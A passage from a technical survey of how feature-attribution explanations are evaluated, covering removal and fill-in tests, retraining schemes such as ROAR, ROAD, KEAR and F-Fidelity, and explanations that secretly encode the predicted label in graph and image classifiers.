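It is harder to say which verdict is right. We would expect a good test to produce a smooth curve, but a bad one could too. FUD also tests only whether the kept pixels are sufficient. Zhu and colleagues decided against the opposite test, which keeps only unimportant pixels, partly because the push away from the predicted class could then act as an attack on the classifier. The test they do run includes the same push, which may cause some of the lost confidence.

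### When the fill puts the evidence back

A realistic fill has the opposite problem to a black patch, because it can restore the evidence that the test removed. *Back to the Baseline* describes a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, so a deletion test removes it. The generator will probably fill the gap around the husky with more snow. When the test later removes the dog, the generator fills that space with snow too. The classifier's husky score stays high throughout, so the faithful heatmap looks wrong.

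This is especially likely with shortcuts, because a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data is often easy to predict from the rest of the image. The test is therefore least reliable for shortcuts, where an auditor most needs it. *Back to the Baseline* concludes that the replacement should not depend on the image, at least until better generators exist.

FUD's push away from the predicted class should reduce the problem, but its fills still seem to restore much of what was removed. With half the pixels removed according to Integrated Gradients, the filled images had a structural similarity of 0.95 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Zhu and colleagues count this as a success because it shows that the images are coherent, but it is also a concern in a removal test. If the kept pixels are scattered across the picture, a good generator can reconstruct most of what lies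 between them, and the classifier's score then reflects nearly the whole photograph.

Hase and colleagues also tried filling gaps in text with words that a language model rated as likely, averaging the prediction over several fills. Accuracy was often more than ten points lower than with the best of the simpler methods. The new words, though plausible, may well have changed what the sentences meant.

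### Replacing features with adversarial ones

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, avoid both black patches and generated content. They first make an adversarial copy of the whole input, a version with small changes chosen to make the model fail. Starting near the original $x$, they take ten steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, without letting any value move further than a set limit. They choose this limit so that the model's accuracy on the full copies is about what guessing would achieve. To remove the features in a set marked by the mask $M$, they copy only those values from the adversarial version $x^{\text{adv}}$:

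$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

The test removes up to half of the input, once starting with the most relevant features and once with the least relevant. Its main score is the average gap between the two accuracy curves, divided by the accuracy lost when the whole input is replaced. The gap is large for a good attribution, because removing its top-ranked features lowers accuracy much more than removing its bottom-ranked ones.

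Hsieh and colleagues compared AIM with zeros and with values interpolated from neighbouring features, on images, sound recordings and EEG recordings of brain activity. Which attribution method scored best again depended on the filler. For spectrograms, which show the frequencies in a sound over time, the methods that scored best with zeros and with interpolation were among the least faithful under AIM.

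To judge the fillers themselves, they ran each test on a random attribution, for which the gap between the curves should be zero. AIM generally came closest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top and bottom features in a random ranking are interchangeable, so the gap averages out to zero over many rankings with any filler, however misleading. The gap that remains in a finite experiment is mostly noise. It is divided by the total loss of accuracy, which is large for AIM by design, so the noise looks smaller for AIM than for fillers with a small total loss.

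They also checked whether the two orders of removal rank the attribution methods the same way. AIM gave the closest agreement in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. For images, it led interpolation by only five combinations to four. Hsieh and colleagues caution that agreement alone does not show a lack of bias, since interpolation can also produce agreement by leaving evidence in place.

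AIM measures how vulnerable a prediction is to hostile changes in a region, not what happens when the region's content is missing. A copyright tag with adversarial pixels, for example, would still look like a tag to a person. Adversarial inputs are also unlike what most models were trained on. Hsieh and colleagues suggest future tests on artificial data where the relevant features are known, which would help settle how much this matters.

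### Removing only a few edges

Another way to keep an input familiar is to remove less of it. Zheng and colleagues do this for graphs with robust fidelity. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random sample of the edges of a graph, in which each edge appears with probability $\alpha$. Then

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[s(G) - s(G - E_{\alpha_1}(G_S))\big], \qquad \text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[s(G) - s(G_S + E_{\alpha_2}(G_{\bar S}))\big].$$

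The first score removes a random share $\alpha_1$ of the explanation's edges. The second keeps the whole explanation and a random share $\alpha_2$ of the other edges. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary Fid+ and Fid-. Leaving the graph unchanged, with $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, avoids strange inputs but gives no information about the explanation. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9 in their experiments, so the first test removes about a tenth of the explanation's edges and the second removes about a tenth of the other edges. They average over 50 samples.

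The nitro group has two bonds, so the chance of removing at least one is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If losing either bond lowers the molecule's score from 0.92 to 0.35, the robust Fid+ is about $0.19 \times 0.57 = 0.11$, compared with 0.57 for the ordinary Fid+. The robust value means little on its own, but it can still be used to rank explanations.

To check the rankings, Zheng and colleagues used four datasets in which a known motif determines the label, and took this motif as the gold standard. They damaged it step by step, dropping some of its edges and adding others from elsewhere in the graph. They measured how bad each resulting explanation was by its edit distance, the number of edge changes between it and the true motif. With a good measure, Fid+ should fall as this distance grows (a rank correlation of −1) and Fid- should rise (+1). The table gives results for two GNN designs, GCN and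 GIN. The task is to classify nodes in Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, and molecules in MUTAG.

| Model and dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The robust scores agreed almost perfectly with the gold standard in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The ordinary scores often had no clear relation to it, or an inverse one. This is good evidence that removing fewer edges helps. The method also needs neither a generator nor any change to the model.

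In the eighth combination, GIN on Tree-Grid, all the fidelity scores ranked the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this task. If so, the gold standard may be wrong here, because this GNN may not rely on the motif.

Robust Fid+ handles redundant cues poorly, as does a small fixed budget. With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, only about 3.6% of samples damage both of two interchangeable nitro groups, so an explanation that correctly includes both scores close to zero.

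### True to the model or true to the data

People disagree about how SHAP should fill in missing features because they disagree about what an explanation is for. Values that fit the remaining features keep the input realistic, while values chosen independently of them can produce combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man in a medical record.

Janzing and colleagues defend independent values with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data they are always equal. At the input (1,1), Shapley values based on fitting values give each feature ¼, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. With independent values, $x_1$ gets ½ and $x_2$ gets 0. Janzing and colleagues argue that we must distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into a program. The features may depend on each other in complicated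 ways, but we can change any of the numbers at will, and only the numbers cause the output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that neither choice is right in general. Their first case is a bank's model of whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value under each choice, then set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking based on independent values, because the other ranking gave credit to features that the model did not use, and changing those did not lower the applicant's predicted risk.

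Their second case is a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model they trained tends to pick one gene from a group that varies together and ignore the others. The ranking based on fitting values recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group. This suits a biologist, who would use the model only to learn about the genes. But training a different model that spreads its weights across related genes worked about as well and took seconds, while estimating the fitting values took six hours.

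Researchers still disagree about when to use each kind, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes. But there is a strong case for using independent values to look for shortcuts, and Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model best for most uses of explanations. If every horse photograph had a copyright tag, fitting values would give credit to the horse even in a classifier that used only the tag. The one exception is when a developer has excluded a sensitive feature such as ethnicity, because fitting values can reveal that the model reconstructs it from other features.

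Being true to the model means accepting inputs that never occur, and the distribution-shift objection began with such inputs. Defenders of removal tests can reply that a model's behaviour on odd inputs is still its behaviour, and for some claims this is enough. The classifier did detect a horse in a picture of a sports car with a copyright tag pasted on it, and anyone could exploit that. ResNet-50's response to black squares is just as real, but it does not show what the network relied on in the photograph of the flatworm.

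A tester therefore has to separate the effect of losing the part from the effect of the filler. One check is to remove a random part of the same size with the same filler, as Jain and colleagues did. If the score drops as much, the filler or the damage probably caused the drop. Another check is to repeat the test with fillers such as blur, a generated fill and a flat colour, which have different faults, and to trust a drop that appears with all of them.

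The edit that exposed the horse classifier's reliance on the tag meets these standards well. About four fifths of the horse photographs in the benchmark had no tag in that corner, so a picture with the tag erased was not unusual. The neural network's prediction also hardly changed on the same edited picture, so the edit probably did not damage the image in some general way.

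## Retraining or fine-tuning the model before testing it

Training a model on inputs with random parts removed, as Hase and colleagues did, exposes it to the replacement value before testing. Experimenters can instead remove the parts that the attribution ranks highest from both the training and test data, train a new model on the altered data, and measure its accuracy. The altered test images then resemble the images the new model was trained on, but the attributions explain the original model's predictions.

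### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
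4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Compare the results with those for randomly chosen pixels. A good attribution should lower accuracy more.

They applied ROAR to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. This took 2,700 training runs because they tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, trained five times on each altered dataset, and repeated the test with a second version that kept the top-ranked pixels.

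When a network was retrained on ImageNet images with a random 90% of the pixels removed, its accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 63.53%. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The remaining pixels thus still held most of the information needed to classify the images, although the original network could not use it.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, on every dataset and at every fraction of pixels removed. They also did no better than a simple edge detector that ignores the model. SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the image, did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed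 pixels scattered across the image.

Researchers still use ROAR to support new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Removing half the pixels and retraining the model lowered accuracy to about 30%, below the result for any competing method. The paper concludes that its method best identifies the features essential to the model's decisions, but ROAR does not test those decisions directly because it measures the accuracy of a retrained model.

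### When the new model learns another cue

Suppose two cues, A and B, each predict the label perfectly, and the original model uses only A. A correct attribution ranks A first. ROAR removes A from every image and trains a new model on the modified images. The new model learns to use B, so accuracy doesn't drop. The tester concludes that A was unimportant, although the original model would have failed without it.

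Retraining is a serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts. If every horse photograph had a copyright tag, a classifier might rely on the tag alone. If the tester erased the tags and trained a new classifier on the edited photographs, it would learn to recognise horses and might do just as well. The tester would then reject a heatmap that had correctly shown that the original classifier relied on the tag.

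Once the tester has chosen which pixels to remove, the original model no longer affects the result. If two models used different features, but an attribution method marked the same pixels for both, ROAR would give both attributions the same score. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which may differ from what the original model used.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model from the original. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model, and that if it doesn't, either the pixels were irrelevant or the same information may have been available elsewhere. Even a drop is indirect evidence, because a method that outlined the main object in each image without using the model would probably lower accuracy too.

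In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) try to deal with redundancy through Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the attributions after each round of retraining. Once the retrained model relies on B, a faithful method should rank B highly, so the next round removes it. On artificial data with four redundant features, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal result, but ordinary ROAR did not.

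Madsen and colleagues then tested four kinds of attribution on eight text datasets. Their score is the area between the accuracy curves for random and attribution-guided removal, as a percentage of the largest possible area. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored −13.9% for an older recurrent network and 56.7% for the language model RoBERTa. No method was best in every case. From the second round on, however, the attributions explain the retrained models rather than the original, and Madsen and colleagues accept that their test can evaluate a model design but not a particular trained model.

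### When the mask reveals the class

Redundancy can explain why accuracy holds up, but not why several methods did worse than random. One reason, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer to the new model. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the tester blanks out that part of the image. The new model can then get the answer just from which side is blank, so accuracy does not fall.

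To see how much this matters, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, which showed where pixels had been removed but not any pixel's color. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered image. Then

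$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy that the new model can reach. The first term on the right, which the tester wants to measure, is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. With a fixed filler colour, the mask is plainly visible in the image, so the third term is close to zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask.

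Text has the same problem. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a method that masks "bad" in negative reviews. The word then remains only in positive reviews, so its presence indicates a positive review.

Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to see by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each diagonal one has a weight of 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD finds all their values together by solving a system of linear equations.

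With a fixed filler and retraining, the ranking of eight attribution methods from removing the most important pixels first was unrelated to the ranking from removing the least important first (a rank correlation of −0.01). ROAD's filler raised this correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining nearly irrelevant, as the correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for removing the most important pixels first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 for removing the least important first. ROAD therefore skips retraining, cutting the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

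ROAD tests the original model without retraining it, so the model cannot learn to use another cue. However, ROAD fills in removed pixels with a form of interpolation, so the rankings may agree partly because evidence stays in the image, as Hsieh and colleagues warned. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue that when either of two pixels is enough to separate the classes, neither ROAR nor ROAD can show which one an attribution should rank higher, because accuracy falls only when both are gone. They instead shift the whole image in the direction opposite to the attribution, use a diffusion model to make the result realistic, and then retrain the model.

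### Negative attributions and keeping the top-ranked part

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives another reason for ROAR's surprising results. Many methods give negative values to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the features with the highest values first, so these negative features stay, and they can be very informative.

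A handwritten 7, for example, contains a stroke that also looks like a 1. In images of 7, the stroke is evidence for the wrong class, so it gets a negative value and ROAR keeps it. In images of 1, it gets a positive value and ROAR removes it. The stroke originally suggested either digit, but in the altered data it appears only in 7s. Cai and colleagues prove that removal makes such shared features more informative about the class.

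Features that support the right class can get negative values too. If a feature adds 1 to the logit of the right class and 2 to the logit of the only other class, the probability of the right class falls, so the feature gets a negative value.

This diagnosis fits an earlier finding by Hooker and colleagues that squaring the values, which removes their signs, was enough to bring the basic methods slightly above random. Cai and colleagues propose either ranking features by the size of their values, ignoring the sign, or using KEAR ("keep and retrain"). KEAR keeps the top-ranked features, removes the rest and retrains the model, so higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues had also tried this but found that it barely separated the methods. Cai and colleagues attribute that result to mixing signed and unsigned attributions in the comparison.

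They also replace retraining with fine-tuning, which starts from the original model's weights. KAFT-C, the version that needs the least computation, keeps the top-ranked features and adjusts only the network's final layer. It uses 10% of the training images and 10% of the training rounds, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR. A companion test, RAFT-C by magnitude, removes the features with the largest values, positive or negative, and also adjusts only the final layer.

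The extended version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), gives these accuracies for handwritten digits with 90% of the pixels removed:

| Test | Better if | Random | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lower | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| KEAR | Higher | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| KAFT-C | Higher | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
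| RAFT-C by magnitude | Lower | 32.9% | 22.1% | 23.1% | 11.4% |

Integrated Gradients is the worst method under ROAR and the best under the other three tests. A new network reached 99.0% accuracy with the tenth of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest and 97.0% with the tenth ranked lowest. The poor ROAR result therefore does not show that the top-ranked pixels were uninformative.

If the original model uses only A, an explanation that wrongly names B still passes KEAR, because a new model can learn B. Leaks through the mask make an explanation look worse than it is under ROAR but better under KEAR, so some of the 99.0% may come from the shape of the kept region. Cai and colleagues also judge the tests partly by whether Integrated Gradients comes first, as they expect from its theory. Integrated Gradients has an advantage in these tests because its reference input is also their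 replacement value.

The tests did not always give the expected result, though. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curves of KAFT-C and RAFT-C by magnitude, where larger is better. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 for ResNet-50 but 3.3 for a Swin Transformer, another kind of image classifier. A version that adds noise along the path scored about 30 for both. One possible cause is cancellation. For $s = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, a straight path from (0,0) to (1,1) gives both features an attribution of zero, although changing either one alone changes $s$.

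### Fine-tuning graph networks

*GInX-Eval* adapts ROAR to GNNs but fine-tunes the original network instead of training a new one. At each level it removes the top-ranked edges from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the GNN, and records one minus the test accuracy as the GInX score. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards methods whose first removals do the most damage:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1-t)\,\big[\text{GInX}(t+0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\big]$$

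A 0.3 fall in accuracy adds 0.3 to the score if it happens when the first 10% of edges are removed, but only 0.06 if it happens when the share removed rises from 80% to 90%.

One check used artificial graphs in which a house or grid motif determined the label. Without fine-tuning, even removing the irrelevant edges first lowered accuracy. With fine-tuning, removing those edges first did not lower accuracy, but removing the motif's edges first lowered it sharply. On MUTAG, deleting edges lowered accuracy much more than setting their weights to zero, which suggests that the GNN could still learn from zero-weight edges.

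Across six datasets, Grad-CAM (a method that uses gradients at a network's later layers), Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer generally did no better than random. GNNExplainer was among the stronger methods. These results reversed much of the order given by ordinary fidelity scores. However, on all but one of the datasets with known motifs, random removal did about as much damage as removing the motifs, which may be because losing a few edges is enough to destroy a motif. Because the test could barely separate the correct answer from a random one on those datasets, it provides only weak evidence against the methods that did no better than random.

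Fine-tuning does not solve the redundancy problem either. The network starts out using A, but it can learn to use B when it is fine-tuned on thousands of graphs without A.

### Fine-tuning on random removals

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, keep the explanations out of the training data. Their method extends robust fidelity, which removes only a random share of the explanation:

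1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole input. One copy serves for testing every attribution method.
2. Remove a random share $\alpha$ of the explanation, but never more than $\beta$ of the whole input, and measure the loss of accuracy.
3. Do the same with the complement.

Because the removals in step 1 are random, the copy cannot learn to read the class from the shape of an explanation. The cap in step 2 keeps the amount removed within the range the copy saw in training. For an input with $d$ parts and an explanation with $s$ parts, the share actually removed is

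$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_{\text{chosen}}, \; \frac{\beta d}{s}\right).$$

For an image of 1,024 pixels with $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is 102 pixels. If the explanation has 512 pixels and the tester chooses to remove half of them, the cap lowers the share removed from 0.5 to 0.2.

To compare tests, Zheng and colleagues took an explanation they considered good and added more and more noise to it. A sound test should rank the noisier versions lower. The table shows the average rank correlation with the correct order when the tests remove the most important pixels. A value of −1 is perfect, and a positive value means noisier explanations tended to score better.

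| Images and starting explanation | Ordinary fidelity | ROAR | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.36 | −0.54 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.71 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.42 | 0.54 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best overall, but robust fidelity, which involves no fine-tuning, did about as well in three of the four cases. When the tests kept the most important pixels instead of removing them, all four gave nearly perfect rankings, which supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping. On two text tasks, even ordinary fidelity was nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest first checking how well a model performs under random removals, and fine-tuning only if it performs badly. The comparison assumes that the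 starting explanation was faithful. If it was not, adding noise may not have made it worse.

### Claims about the original model

The procedures differ in how much of the original model they preserve. Suppose again that A and B each predict the label, but the original model uses only A.

| Procedure | Model that makes the test predictions | Can the result show that the original uses A and not B? |
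|---|---|---|
| ROAD | The original | Yes, if the filler neither disturbs the model nor leaves A recognisable |
| ROAR, KEAR | A new model for each explanation | No, because a new model can learn either cue |
| Recursive ROAR | A series of new models | No, but it can show that models of this design can use both |
| GInX-Eval | The original, fine-tuned without the explanation | Only if fine-tuning does not teach it B |
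| KAFT-C | The original with an adjusted final layer | Only if the earlier layers do not already represent B |
| F-Fidelity | The original, fine-tuned on random removals | Only if fine-tuning does not teach it to fall back on B |

The condition for KAFT-C may often fail. A network pretrained on ImageNet probably represents horses in its earlier layers even if its final layer relies on a copyright tag, and adjusting that layer could make the network start using those representations. F-Fidelity has a similar weakness, because fine-tuning with random removals trains a model to use a second cue when the first is missing.

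Retraining is better suited to questions about the data than to questions about a particular model. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier could work without copyright tags can erase them from the photographs, retrain, and measure the accuracy. An auditor of a finished classifier needs predictions from that classifier, but can also learn from a retrained one. Suppose erasing the tags greatly reduces the original classifier's accuracy, erasing random patches of the same size does not, and a classifier retrained without the tags is accurate. The most likely explanation is that the original relied on the tags, although the photographs contained other evidence it could have learned to use.

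## Explanations that pass removal tests and still mislead

Testing the original model avoids the problems of retraining, but an explanation can still pass the test without showing what the prediction depends on. This is a particular risk when a model selects its own explanation. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in GNNs with a built-in selector.

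### The green and violet nodes

In the main example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the model must predict whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, unconnected to anything else. Since both are always present, neither gives information about the answer.

The model's selector reads the whole graph, but its classifier receives only the subgraph that the selector picks. Together they can reach perfect accuracy as follows:

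1. The selector counts the red and blue nodes.
2. If there are more blue nodes, it passes only the violet node to the classifier. Otherwise it passes only the green node.
3. The classifier answers "more blue" when it receives violet and "not more blue" when it receives green.

A user would see only a highlighted green or violet node and learn nothing about the count that determined the answer. This is called a label-encoding explanation because the choice of subset signals the predicted label, even though its content does not support that label. A model with the two colours swapped would be just as accurate.

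Azzolin and colleagues prove that common training objectives permit such codes. Suppose every graph contains the same set of marker nodes, one for each class, and the selector always gives a node either full relevance or none. Then a model that uses the marker nodes as a code achieves the lowest possible expected loss for five GNN designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. The code leads to no prediction errors, and four of the five objectives also penalise larger explanations, so a single node is ideal. An explanation that showed the dozens of red nodes the model actually uses would have a higher loss. The theorem does not show that training will find the code.

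### Testing explanations known to be bad

To see whether models can learn such codes, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and a third design, DIR, on four datasets. They added a term to the loss that rewarded highlighting uninformative nodes chosen in advance. In MUTAG, these were hydrogen atoms for one class and carbon atoms for the other. In short texts labelled by sentiment, they were a comma and a full stop that the researchers had added to every text.

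Accuracy never fell by more than two percentage points compared with normal training, and it sometimes rose. The largest rise was from 42% to 95%, for DIR on handwritten digits. In 11 of the 12 combinations of design and dataset, the explanations closely matched the chosen nodes.

The researchers then measured how many of these explanations each faithfulness test rejected. Sufficiency tests rejected an explanation if changing the rest of the input changed the prediction, and necessity tests rejected it if changing the explanation left the prediction the same. The ranges cover the three designs, and higher values are better. The last column shows results for a new test the paper proposes.

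| Dataset | Fid+ | Fid- | Robust Fid- | Extension sufficiency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 38–58% | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| MUTAG | 4–5% | 21–70% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| Short texts | 9–44% | 8–51% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

The coloured nodes show why the older tests miss these explanations. When Fid+ removes the green node, the classifier no longer receives the node's signal and the prediction changes, so the node counts as necessary. That is correct for the classifier, but the user wants to know what made the selector choose green, which Fid+ does not test. Other tests of necessity have the same weakness.

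Fid- keeps only the green node. The graph then has no red or blue nodes, so blue nodes still don't outnumber red ones and the answer stays the same. The test is at fault here because it uses only one replacement for the complement, and that replacement happens to preserve the answer. Robust Fid- uses many replacements, but it removes only edges, and the answer depends only on nodes.

### The extension sufficiency test

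The extension sufficiency test (EST) keeps the explanation $G_S$ and considers every graph $G'$ that contains it and lies within the original graph $G$:

$$\text{EST}(G_S, G) = \max_{G_S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model's output and $d$ measures how much it changes. The test records the largest change, so lower is better. If $d$ counts only changes in the predicted class, a value of zero means the explanation is sufficient in the strict sense, with deletions as the only allowed changes to the input.

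Suppose a graph has three red nodes and two blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. Deleting two red nodes leaves more blue than red, so the selector switches to violet, the prediction changes, and the explanation fails. If the explanation is the violet node, deleting all the red and blue nodes changes the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the full test accepts every minimal sufficient reason and rejects any subgraph that preserves the prediction on its own but not when other parts of the graph are present.

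The full test requires too much computation, because the number of possible graphs grows exponentially. The experiments instead used 50 random graphs per explanation, keeping each node outside the explanation with probability ½. This probably explains why about half of the bad explanations of coloured nodes passed. With 60 red and 40 blue nodes, a random graph has more blue than red only 1.8% of the time, so 50 graphs expose the code in about 59% of cases. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, they almost never do. For GSAT, using more graphs raised the rejection rate from 49% to about 65%.

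The test can also reject faithful explanations, because it too is open to distribution shift. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk to miss fewer misleading explanations. To measure how often the test rejects faithful explanations, they trained models to highlight everything relevant, such as all the red nodes when red was in the majority. The test rejected at most 7% of these explanations on average. A test that replaces the complement with one from another graph rejected between 35% and 93% of them, although it had rejected 99% of the bad explanations on MUTAG.

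The test cannot detect redundant content, and an explanation that includes the whole graph always passes. When GSAT produced its own explanations for the short texts, it highlighted every word, and the test rejected none of these explanations.

### Codes without manipulation, and a hidden shortcut

Similar explanations appeared when the researchers trained the models normally, with settings that favoured small explanations. In one run on the coloured nodes, they allowed DIR to select only 1% of each graph, and it highlighted the violet node for one class and usually a single blue node for the other. Fid- rejected none of these explanations, while EST rejected 47%. On handwritten digits, SMGNN highlighted background pixels and still reached 87% accuracy.

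Other models gave sensible explanations. GSAT highlighted the digits, and SMGNN picked out emotional words in the short texts. EST rejected only 2% of GSAT's explanations and 4% of SMGNN's. The 1% limit for DIR was deliberately extreme, so these results show that codes can arise without manipulation, but they don't show how common such codes are.

Azzolin and colleagues coloured two corner patches of each digit image with a colour that identified the class, then trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit. Accuracy was close to 100%, and the explanations looked ideal. But when the researchers replaced the corner colours with those of another class, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. Both models relied on a shortcut, the corner colours, that their explanations left out. Robust Fid- rejected 16% of GSAT's explanations and none of SMGNN's, while EST rejected about half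 for each model.

### A general definition of encoding

The problem also occurs outside graphs. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined L2X, a method that trains a selector and a classifier together. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits with only one pixel selected per image. The selector identifies the digit and picks a pixel position that the classifier has learned to associate with it. The pixel's value alone could not identify a digit this accurately.

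Jethani and colleagues expose such codes with a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, which cannot learn the selector's code because it is trained on inputs with random parts masked. Given the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X classified only 11.4% of the digits correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing. An evaluator retrained on the selector's choices would learn the code, a version of the mask leak in ROAR that *Don't be fooled* (2023) also describes.

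Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let $x_S$ be the values in the explanation subset $S$, let $y$ be the label, and let $E_S$ be the event that the method selects $S$. The explanation encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability,

$$P(y \mid x_S, E_S) \neq P(y \mid x_S).$$

In other words, knowing that the method selected $S$ gives information about the label beyond the values in $S$. For example, suppose a method highlights a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Neither feature is evidence for the diagnosis, but anyone who knows this rule can tell the diagnosis from which one is highlighted.

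An explanation can also encode when the highlighted part is relevant without showing the feature that determines this. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts the risk of death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. An explanation that highlights only the scan leaves out the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

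Puli and colleagues reduce this case to three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. The explanation shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never $c$. Given only that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when $c = 1$) and 0.5 (when $c = 0$). Given also that the method selected $a$, which reveals that $c = 1$, the probability is 0.9.

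This explanation gets the best possible ROAR score, because the coins that remain after its removal carry no information about the label. EVAL-X can favour it too. Its score here is the average log-probability that the evaluator gives to the label from the selected values alone:

$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

An explanation that always shows $c$ encodes nothing, but it scores only $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If explanations can have any size, the one with the highest EVAL-X score never encodes. The example shows that this guarantee fails when explanations must be small, which is usually necessary for people to understand them.

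Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight times the mutual information between the label and the selection, given the selected values. In the coin example, the mutual information is about 0.10, so the weight of 20 they use in experiments lowers the score from −0.44 to about −2.5. With a large enough weight, any non-encoding explanation scores higher than any encoding one.

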